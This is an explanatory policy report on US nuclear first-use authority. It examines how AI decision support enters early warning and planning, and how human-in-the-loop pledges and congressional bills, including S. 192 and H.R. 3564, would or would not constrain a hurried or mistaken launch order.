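# Human confirmation and time-delay rules for nuclear first strikes decided with AI support

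## How is a nuclear strike ordered, and where does AI enter?

Human confirmation and time-delay rules limit the power to use nuclear weapons first by preventing a national leader from starting a nuclear war alone or immediately. A rule might require legislators to consent, a second official to certify the order, or a fixed period to pass while people check the evidence. Most of the detailed proposals come from the United States, where the president currently needs nobody's agreement. Artificial intelligence affects all of them because software that detects missiles, sorts intelligence or drafts plans supplies part of what the human would be confirming.

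"First use" means any use of nuclear weapons before the opponent has used them. A "first strike" is a first use meant to destroy much of the opponent's nuclear force, so that little remains to retaliate with. One small weapon fired at an invading army would be a first use but not a first strike. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

### Who can give the order

The American arrangement is called sole authority. The president may ask for advice, but according to the Congressional Research Service, he does not need the agreement of his military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule him. The power comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain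 of command. Even the secretary of defense may have no part. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the commanders unless the president directs otherwise. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, considers this exception the likely reason the launch protocol skips the secretary.

Officers have to obey an order only if it is legal. An order to use nuclear weapons must comply with the laws of armed conflict, which require military necessity, proportionality and a distinction between combatants and civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Apart from these laws, it finds no legal barrier to first use.

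The command system beneath the president has two aims, which specialists call the always/never rule. The weapons must always work exactly as the president orders, and nobody must ever be able to use them without his explicit authorisation. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first aim positive control and the second negative control. The two conflict, since an extra lock or signature makes an unauthorised launch less likely but a late or failed launch more likely. Negative control guards against accidents and against people below the president, but not against a president who is mistaken. Confirmation and delay rules are attempts to fill that gap.

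### From the first sensor to the launch crews

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links that a government uses to warn its nuclear forces and give them orders. If Russia fired missiles at the United States, an American infrared satellite would detect the hot exhaust about one minute after launch, according to a minute-by-minute timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament. The missiles' engines would burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite would immediately send its data to several centres, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and the Pentagon's command centre.

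Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes and should detect the missiles some minutes later. Hays describes a standing requirement that warning come from independent kinds of sensor, here heat and radar, so that one fault cannot produce a convincing false warning. Satellite data alone might still be enough to wake the president. The United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, so a warning of an attack from the south would be harder to corroborate.

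Officers assess warnings of an attack in a series of secure, scripted calls. They first hold a threat conference to judge the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they convene a missile attack conference to work out the details of the attack and the response with the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and STRATCOM. In 1979, when a training tape at NORAD falsely showed a Soviet attack, officers convened the first conference but not the second.

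When a warning reaches the president, his advisers describe the attack and explain his options. He may also consult allies if the crisis allows. A military aide who stays near him carries the "football", a case with prepared war plans and communications equipment. The president can pick a prepared plan or, given time, ask STRATCOM to draw up another. The options range from a limited strike, through attacks on the opponent's nuclear forces, to a full-scale exchange. He then proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from the "biscuit", a card he carries.

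The Pentagon centre and STRATCOM turn the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it by several routes at once. These include satellite and radio links, and an aircraft that trails a long antenna to send very-low-frequency signals, which can reach a submerged submarine. Launch crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authorised code. Bombers can turn back after take-off but missiles cannot, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, stresses in a timeline that a president has no way to countermand the order if the alarm proves false.

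All these later checks test only whether the order is genuine. The procedure relies on the conferences and the president to judge whether the warning was true and the decision sound, and that stage has the least time.

### Where the thirty minutes go

A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) estimates that a missile launched from a submarine can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. If the United States wants to fire its own land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, it must complete every step within that time.

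According to a separate brief by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for everything that comes before. A declassified 1975 report from RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). If the missiles need to be that far away before the first warheads arrive, the president would have to give the order by about minute 23.

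The president has even less time to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative brief gives a maximum of twelve minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it under ten. Both figures are estimates. Much of the remaining time is spent confirming that an attack is really under way, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline illustrates. By either estimate, faster assessment could give the president more time.

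Congress asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, to study this problem. Its analysts were most worried about decision time in an attack on the national leadership. To gain time, they suggested better sensors and earlier planning. Staff would begin drafting options when signs of a coming crisis appeared, rather than waiting until missiles were launched.

The thirty-minute limit applies only if the president wants to fire before the warheads land. The Congressional Research Service points out that he can wait, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and missile submarines might survive an attack on American soil.

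### Four situations with different clocks

In a deliberate first use, the president orders a nuclear strike when no nuclear attack is on its way. The aim might be to stop a conventional defeat, or to destroy an opponent's arsenal in the middle of a war. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may in some scenarios have days or weeks to deliberate. Because no incoming missile limits the time to decide, a delay for consultation does the least harm in this case.

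A pre-emptive strike is based on intelligence that the opponent is about to attack. Planners call this strategic warning, while tactical warning comes from sensors once missiles are flying. According to documents at the National Security Archive, the first unified American war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included both pre-emptive and retaliatory options. Hays illustrates what strategic warning might look like today with a crisis in which no one has fired, but Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles, intruders have entered NATO's computer networks, and satellites have detected heat that may or may not come from launch preparations. An opponent who feared an American strike would do many of the same things, so more data of this kind would not necessarily show whether it intended to attack.

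Launch under attack, also called launch on warning, means firing after sensors report missiles in flight and before they land. (Hays, however, uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.) The thirty-minute limit applies in this case. The United States deliberately leaves unclear how far it depends on this option. Reagan-era policy, according to documents in the National Security Archive, was to avoid relying irrevocably on launch on warning but to leave Soviet planners uncertain, and Hays finds a similar ambiguity in the current posture.

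If leaders wait for detonations before retaliating, they know that an attack has happened. They are still uncertain about who is responsible, which forces have survived and whether anyone with authority can still reach those forces. British submarine captains carry letters from the prime minister in case all contact is lost. Hays knows of no public evidence that American captains have anything similar.

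A president who launches on a false warning believes he is retaliating, but nobody has attacked, and his missiles are the first nuclear weapons in the war. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, notes in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that American strategy also threatens the opponent's nuclear forces. A large launch on a false warning would therefore differ from a deliberate first strike only in intention.

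The Congressional Research Service reports that the legislators and analysts who debate sole authority agree that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress. A rule on first use would naturally exempt that case, but the exemption would depend on whether the attack was real, and ten minutes after the first alarm the only evidence would come from the warning system. A rule that didn't address warnings would therefore still allow a president to start a nuclear war by mistake, in response to a false alarm.

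People disagree about how dangerous that route is. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that time pressure raises the chance of a launch based on faulty sensor data or a computer glitch. Others, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes their view, reply that the president can always wait for more information, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This reply is persuasive in ordinary times but weaker in the kind of crisis Hays describes, where leaders already expect the worst when the signal comes in.

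### AI at each step

Early warning has been partly automated since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data. The first missile warning radars filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s warning satellites relied on automatic recognition of a missile's infrared signature. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present early warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. AI decision support would automate more of the detecting, sorting, summarising and recommending, but a human would still make the decision.

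The most developed use of AI in early warning is telling missiles from other objects. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for picking out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Two other ideas are still only proposals, as far as the public record shows. Software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches, and it could scan sensor readings for patterns that point to a broken instrument. Detecting broken instruments would address a known problem, since technical failures caused several past false alarms.

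Work on combining data from many sensors has gone a little further and reached procurement. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies in September 2026 for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software is to merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and to issue alerts with a confidence score. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The specification covers work in which an analyst approves each step, work that a human only supervises, and fully automated work. This is a request for bids for space and missile defence, and a working system is still a long way off. But the upgraded early warning radars also serve missile defence, so such a tool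 could end up close to nuclear warning without anyone giving it a nuclear task.

The difference between five seconds and fifty matters little in a thirty-minute window. If AI gives the president more time, it will be by helping people become confident in an assessment sooner. Hays is hopeful that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences among more decision makers. That depends on officials using the saved minutes to deliberate, and on operators checking what a confidence score is based on. The tendency to accept the score without checking is known as automation bias.

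The best evidence of actual AI use comes from conventional war and concerns intelligence and planning. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a system meant to draft options for US commanders, with no reported connection to nuclear plans.

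A nuclear version remains a proposal. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi imagines software that would alert a president when a target matters little to his political aim or when other weapons have already destroyed it. Such a tool would fit best into what STRATCOM calls adaptive planning, which means drafting tailored options during a crisis.

After the president has chosen, AI has hardly any documented role. Hays says it could spot irregularities during authentication and reroute messages around jammed or damaged links. He also warns that the designers of permissive action links deliberately added friction to the process, and that software built for speed could gradually reduce it. Vaddi raises a more distant possibility, in which a president approves an option as a whole and autonomous weapons already in the region carry it out without his approving each strike. No American nuclear delivery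 system works that way now.

In a table of illustrative risks, Hays puts launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models in the highest class. Hays rates automated sorting of information in command centres, which shapes what leaders see, as a medium risk and predictive maintenance as a low one. Some of the clearest demand for AI is also in maintenance. According to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for missile maintenance data that now sits in about sixty systems.

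It is harder to establish how far AI has entered NC3 itself, partly because the accounts differ somewhat. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. That looks too strong, because in March of that year General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, had told the Senate of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", in testimony that Hays quotes. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon, but they mention continuing work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that in August 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI among the Pentagon's simultaneous tasks, but did not say in those remarks that AI would be integrated into NC3.

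Hays wrote in January 2026 that US Strategic Command is exploring AI, but that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to place it at the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States has also promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a nuclear strike cannot proceed until a person authorises it. Chris McGuire, who worked on that promise in government, told ChinaTalk that people misread it as "no AI in NC3". He thinks AI belongs throughout the warning system, and only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president.

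AI may influence that decision without being part of NC3. Shanahan thinks AI is almost certain to spread through neighbouring systems, including intelligence and surveillance sensors and conventional weapons, and through staff use of language models to frame problems. Reports from all of these inform what a president is told in a crisis, and the president and his advisers may not know which parts AI has shaped.

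## What do present rules on human control require?

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have publicly accepted that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons as militaries adopt AI. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus". The governments have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle. The fact sheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

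The statements are worded similarly but apply to different parts of the process. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons or the steps that carry it out. Others also cover the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding, the stage at which a false alarm would do harm.

The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't settle what human control requires. The Pentagon defined it in 2012 for autonomous weapons to mean that a human operator must select specific targets and authorise the attack on them. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine but does not have to approve anything. This distinction works well enough for a drone with one operator, but it is harder to apply to a president's briefing, where the human might be a radar analyst, a general or the president.

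### Promises about the decision and its execution

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed a similarly narrow principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover the evidence on which either leader would decide, so China or the United States could hand its whole warning assessment to software and still keep to it, provided that a person chose whether to fire.

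China addressed the subject again in a November 2025 white paper, which calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". Preventing unauthorised actions is negative control, which an authorised launch on a false warning would not violate.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" may cover more than a launch, such as putting missiles on alert. But the promise probably doesn't cover warning assessments, which are not obviously decisions. Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 acknowledges that the country's "strategic systems" may use AI, and pledges human political control of its nuclear weapons however AI is used.

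The American statute focuses on what happens after the decision. It is Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Under its central clause, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards through the functioning of weapons systems, through the validation of communications from command authorities, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

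A positive action is presumably something like turning a key, rather than letting a machine proceed unless somebody objects. Both this action and validating a communication, which means checking that an order is genuine, come after the president has decided. Section 1638 therefore protects the part of the procedure that sealed codes and two-person crews already protect best. It does not cover the conferences in which officers judge whether an attack is real.

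Supporters have claimed more for the section than its wording supports. The Center for AI Policy summarises it as keeping nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", but the clause does not contain the word "meaningful". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) presents it as the same policy that Biden and Xi agreed, although the two presidents referred to the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Congress referred to the execution of that decision. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, acknowledges in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, which seems right.

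The section's legal force is also modest. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, it is headed "Sense of Congress", the form in which Congress records an opinion. Its policy clause uses the verb "should".

### Promises about what informs the decision

The United States, Britain and France went further in August 2022, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Informing" seems to include warning of an attack, so the analyst's reading of the satellite data, the threat conference and the president's briefing all look like critical actions. If one of these governments let software send an attack assessment straight to its leader, it would break this commitment but not the promise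 in the Biden–Xi statement.

The paper's commitment does not specify what the human has to do. An officer could be "involved" either by comparing the radar returns with the satellite data and overruling the software, or by reading a confidence score aloud to the president. "Control" suggests something more demanding, but the commitment does not define it. It also does not specify which actions are critical, though the three governments presumably did not mean to undo the automatic filtering that early warning radars already do.

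The 2022 wording of the American promise permits AI in early warning but also calls for a person there. Chris McGuire's reading, that only the decision has to stay with the president, is therefore incomplete.

A 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI repeated the phrase in its *Blueprint for Action*, which Pakistan endorsed along with the three governments. The blueprint calls human control "especially crucial", which is weaker than a commitment to keep it.

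American wording has shifted since then. The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use. The Trump administration promised in its May 2026 national report to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, which is probably right in substance.

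Read strictly, though, the two versions differ. The first requires a human for every critical action. The second omits the words "all actions critical to", so one human somewhere in the briefing process might be enough. But the second also adds "in all cases", which leaves no room for an emergency exception, such as for an attack on the national leadership. It is unclear from the wording alone whether officials intended either change.

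Russia stated in its national report to the 2026 conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders (unofficial translation). This statement is the broadest of those covered here, because the field of nuclear weapons includes everything from the first radar to the warhead. It may also be the least specific, because it identifies no step at which a person has to act.

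Russia has resisted more exact language. Commenting on a UN resolution in December 2024, it opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements, along with terms such as "traceability" and "explainability", because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, but international law does not clearly define "decisive role" either. Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse "meaningful human control" over decisions to use the weapons, so the states in this loose consensus do not even use the same terms.

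### The American bills of 2026

Several members of Congress tried in 2026 to turn the principle into a prohibition, as a bipartisan group had in 2023. Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office writes in its summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, that the launch decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Slotkin is concerned with machines here, but "solely" also restates the president's sole authority, which bills requiring congressional consent would limit.

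Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. It would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to execute a launch. The targeting ban would also cover the planning of the president's options, so an option with targets chosen by AI would break the rule even if a human later approved it.

Gillibrand's bill also has the most detailed account of what the responsible human needs. For AI uses that the secretary of defense designates as "high-consequence", that person must have:

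- training in how the system fails;
- access to the basis for its significant outputs, as far as is technically feasible;
- the authority and practical ability to override it or turn it off;
- a procedure for passing uncertain or anomalous outputs to other people for review.

Before anyone deploys such a system, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested it realistically, documented its limits and prepared a fallback. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice.

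These provisions would be useful for early warning, but they might not apply to it. The bill's definition of a high-consequence use includes nuclear command, control and communications, but its list of categories that the secretary must designate does not include them separately, so whether the provisions apply might depend largely on the secretary's choice. The list also includes AI that selects nuclear targets or executes a launch, which would make such AI eligible for approval, but a later section bans it outright. Presumably the ban would prevail.

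The Senate Armed Services Committee took a narrower approach in its defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1647 would bar the secretary of defense from using AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provided otherwise. This probably does not cover a tool that advises the president, although "for the decision" could be read that way. Elsewhere the section refers to AI capabilities that "support" a decision to engage a target, and it defines such a decision as a determination by a human official, so the drafters would probably have mentioned decision support in the ban if they had meant to include it.

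If so, the ban would prohibit what American procedure already excludes, since only the president can give the order. It would still have some value as a barrier to delegating the decision to a machine in the future.

The section's other safeguards would probably not cover nuclear warning either, because they apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting engagements. One is a repository for incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting, but a false missile alarm from warning software would not clearly belong in it. The drafters also describe the whole section as temporary, until the technology needs less direct oversight.

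The ban's progress through Congress is clear up to the last step. On 8 June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the bill on which the ban was largely based, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The committee finished its draft of the defense authorization bill on 10 June, without Gillibrand's targeting ban, and reported it to the Senate on 15 June. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, which Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) compares with the Senate committee's.

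On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. It is unconfirmed whether that text includes the launch ban, and both chambers still had to pass the bill after its release. Until the ban's status in the text is known, it is best treated as a proposal that one Senate committee approved.

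### One two-minute approval, nine texts

Suppose software merges satellite and radar data and reports a missile attack with high confidence. An officer approves the assessment and reads it to the president. Two minutes later the president approves a prepared option, and launch crews carry it out. The table applies each text to this case as if it bound the United States.

| Text | What it reserves for humans | Does the example satisfy it? |
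|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Actions that execute the president's decision | Yes |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | All critical actions that inform or execute the decision | Probably; the officer was involved, but "control" is arguable |
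| US national report, 2026 | Informing and executing the decision, "in all cases" | Yes |
| Russian national report, 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Yes |
| Slotkin's bill | Launch and detonation | Yes |
| Gillibrand's bill | Selecting targets and executing a launch | Yes, if people chose the option's targets |
| Senate committee's bill | The decision to initiate a launch | Yes, on the likelier reading |

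If the software's alert bypassed the officer and went straight to the president's screen, the Biden–Xi and Indian statements, section 1638, Slotkin's bill and the Senate committee's ban would still allow it. The arrangement would conflict with the 2022 joint paper, because no human would have taken part in a critical step that informed the decision. The American report of 2026 is harder to apply, since an official could argue that the president, reading the alert, was the human in the loop. Russia could likewise argue that a president who gave the order had played the decisive role.

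Putting the officer back would satisfy the joint paper but might add very little checking, because the paper's commitment doesn't require the officer to examine the basis for the confidence score. Gillibrand's bill would help if its high-consequence rules applied, since the officer would have training and some access to the reasons for the alert. But its procedure for escalating doubtful cases works only if someone has doubts, and a false alarm with a high confidence score might not raise any. A later section covers how often people catch such errors.

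None of the nine texts sets a minimum time between the warning and the order, so a president who approved the option in ten seconds would comply. None requires a second person to approve the strike. The senior official in Gillibrand's bill approves only the software, months or years earlier. None sets a standard of evidence for the attack itself, not even the warning system's own requirement for independent kinds of sensor.

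The texts also apply equally to first use and retaliation. They are meant to stop a machine from taking the president's place. A president who ordered a first strike against the advice of every adviser present would not violate them, as long as people had picked the targets.

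## What would the consent or consultation of legislators add?

The promises and bills about AI would leave a president free to order a first strike against the advice of everyone around him. Proposals to involve Congress respond to that problem. Legislators have one advantage over any general or cabinet secretary who might object, because the president did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them.

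The proposals differ in how much power they would give legislators. If a law requires authorisation, a strike is illegal until Congress, or some part of it, votes to approve the strike. If it requires consultation, the president must hear legislators' views but can then ignore them. Notification only means that somebody tells legislators about the strike. Certification is a signed statement by a named official that an order meets some condition, such as being lawful. The official usually belongs to the president's own administration but could, at least in theory, stop a strike by refusing to sign.

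Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites polling in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. That figure does not show which remedy they would prefer. Few members of Congress have signed on to the bills that would limit this authority, and Dumbacher thinks the bills are unlikely to advance.

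### From Fulbright's amendment to Stone's committee

The Senate has voted on the idea once, in April 1972, when it rejected an amendment from Senator William Fulbright by 68 votes to 10. The amendment would have forbidden first use without the explicit approval of Congress, unless enemy nuclear weapons were already in the air or had detonated. Rudesill, in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), warns against treating the vote as a judgement on what Congress may do. Twenty-two senators did not vote, the amendment also affected conventional forces, and several senators wanted to debate nuclear weapons in a separate bill.

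Four years later, a House subcommittee obtained a background study on the question, the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), and then held the hearings published as *First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1976). Congress did not hold another hearing on nuclear command until November 2017. Afterward, the chairman of the committee that held it told journalists that he did "not see a legislative solution today", the Union of Concerned Scientists reported.

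Jeremy Stone (1984), director of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed the most detailed of the older plans in *Common Ground*. It called for a committee of about a dozen senior members of Congress. In a conventional war that Congress had not declared, the president could not use nuclear weapons first unless a majority of the committee agreed. The committee could meet in secret, and it could approve or refuse a request but never propose a strike. Before passing on the order, the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would confirm with the secretary of state that the committee had approved it.

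Stone argued that there would be time for this because no country loses a conventional war in minutes. He quoted Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Rush, who had testified in 1973 that NATO's nuclear forces in Europe would not plausibly be overrun, destroyed or used within two days.

He was willing to let the president decide alone in two other cases, launch under attack and a pre-emptive strike, but he had doubts about both exemptions. He wrote that anyone who thought launching on warning was more likely to start an accidental war than to counter a real attack might disagree with the first. He also worried that a president could bypass the committee in Europe by claiming that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Most later proposals contain one or both exemptions.

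### A declaration of war that names the strike

Senator Edward Markey introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* as S. 192 on 22 January 2025. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the same text in the House a day later as H.R. 669. The bill would forbid spending federal money on a "first-use nuclear strike" unless Congress had passed a declaration of war "that expressly authorizes such strike".

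This condition would be very hard to meet. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, as Mulligan (2017) notes in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a legal memorandum for Congress on an earlier version of the bill. The resolutions that authorised force after the attacks of September 2001 and against Iraq in 2002 would not qualify, and neither would a declaration of war that did not mention nuclear weapons. The president would need Congress's approval even to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on American soil. He would also need it for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, because S. 192 has no exception for an attack that seems imminent.

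The definition of a first use has changed since 2017. In the version that Mulligan examined, an American strike was a first use unless the president determined that the enemy had "first launched a nuclear strike". A president who believed a false alarm could have made that finding alone. Under S. 192, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must first confirm to him that "there has been a nuclear strike" against the United States, its territories or certain allies. Without their confirmation, his order counts as a first use even if he believes the enemy has already struck.

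S. 192 would let either the secretary or the chairman block a nuclear response by declining to confirm that an attack had happened. At present their role is "purely advisory", according to a December 2024 letter to President Biden on the website of Senator Markey's office. In a false alarm, these two officials would provide the check, although people usually describe the bill as a check by Congress.

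The bill neither exempts launch under attack nor defines "a nuclear strike", so how it would treat such a launch is uncertain. If the phrase means a detonation, the president could not launch on warning without a declaration from Congress. If it includes missiles in flight, the secretary and the chairman could confirm a strike from sensor data, and a false alarm that convinced them both would remove the need for that declaration. The first reading seems more natural, particularly because the drafters dropped the word "launched". The two officials would have to choose between the readings within minutes, presumably with legal advice prepared beforehand.

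Even on the looser reading, a warning from software would not be enough, because two named people would have to vouch for it. But the drafters did not allow deputies to step in if one of the two was dead or unreachable, which is likely in an attack on Washington. They also did not limit the president to striking the country that attacked. Read literally, the text would let him use nuclear weapons against China after a confirmed North Korean strike on South Korea. This looks like a drafting error, since the 2017 text referred to a strike by "the enemy".

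### A certificate that a launch warning cancels

Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, H.R. 3564, requires much less. The president must decide that the strike is in the country's best interests, which a president would presumably do without the law. The secretary of defense must then send five congressional leaders from both parties a certification that the decision is "valid and legal".

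The leaders would be notified but would have no vote, and the president would not have to wait for their reply. Only the secretary could stop the strike, by refusing to certify it, and the president could dismiss a secretary who refused.

The certification must reach the leaders "not more than 7 days before" the strike. This limits the age of the certification but does not impose a seven-day wait, so one sent a minute before the strike would be valid. The limit has some use, because a certification made at the start of a war would not count for a strike months later. But it does not slow a hurried decision or require the secretary to certify again if the evidence changes during the week.

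H.R. 3564 waives the certificate in three cases: when Congress has declared war, when the strike responds to a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally, and "during a launch-on-warning scenario". The bill defines a nuclear attack as one or more detonations on American or allied territory. A launch-on-warning scenario exists when American early warning systems "have detected a launch of a missile" on course to hit that territory.

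Nobody has to confirm that detection. This is odd, because the bill requires the secretary and the chairman to jointly confirm that a foreign country has carried out a nuclear attack before an American strike stops counting as a first use. An unconfirmed reading from the warning system is enough to waive the certificate. If AI-assisted software mistook a satellite launch or a sensor fault for an incoming missile, the certificate would be waived just when a second look was most useful. A lawyer could fairly object that a system cannot "detect" a launch that never took place, but nobody could apply that distinction in the few minutes when it mattered.

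The exemption also covers more than false alarms. The missile need not carry a nuclear warhead, and the president's strike need not target whoever fired it. The bill counts the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia as allies. In a war in Korea or Europe, conventional missiles might be heading for allied territory every day, and each would create a launch-on-warning scenario. The duty to certify could therefore lapse in the wars in which a president might consider using nuclear weapons first.

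The bill is too narrow in another respect. If an enemy destroyed an American aircraft carrier in mid-ocean with a nuclear weapon, an American nuclear reply would count as a first use because the detonation was not on anyone's territory. The bill that Stone's organisation drafted in 1975 avoided this problem by applying only "so long as no nuclear weapons have been used by others".

A better exemption would be fairly easy to write. It could require the secretary and the chairman to confirm, from independent kinds of sensor, that a nuclear attack was under way, and cover only strikes on the country responsible. These checks would use up some of the minutes the exemption is meant to save.

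### Consultation without a veto, and two more signatures

Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, emphasize regular consultation more than congressional votes. In a December 2019 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which they chair, they recommend a permanent council of congressional leaders that would meet regularly with the administration about war and peace. Senior members would receive a briefing at least once a year on the president's guidance for nuclear use. In a crisis, the president would consult, "when possible", at least the party leaders of both chambers. Moniz and Nunn argue that consultation in a crisis depends on trust, which people cannot build during one.

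The paper also proposes letting Congress require its own authorisation for first use, except in self-defence against an attack that "has begun or is imminent". This is meant to stop preventive strikes, which target countries that might become threats later. A pre-emptive strike would remain the president's decision, but the paper does not specify who would judge whether an attack is imminent. That judgement would rest on intelligence that AI tools might have sorted and summarised. A confident but mistaken assessment could remove the need for authorisation, which could not happen under S. 192.

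In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose a check that does not involve legislators. The secretary of defense would certify that an order is valid, meaning that it definitely comes from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it is legal. Either could delegate the task. The secretary would not be certifying that the order was wise, or that the intelligence behind it was true.

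The proposal is meant to solve two opposite problems. Everyone might obey a president who orders a first use without proper thought, or officers might refuse a president who has good reasons. Requiring two signatures would give officers a lawful ground for resisting in the first case and reassurance in the second. It would also make it harder for an intruder to insert a false order, though not a false warning.

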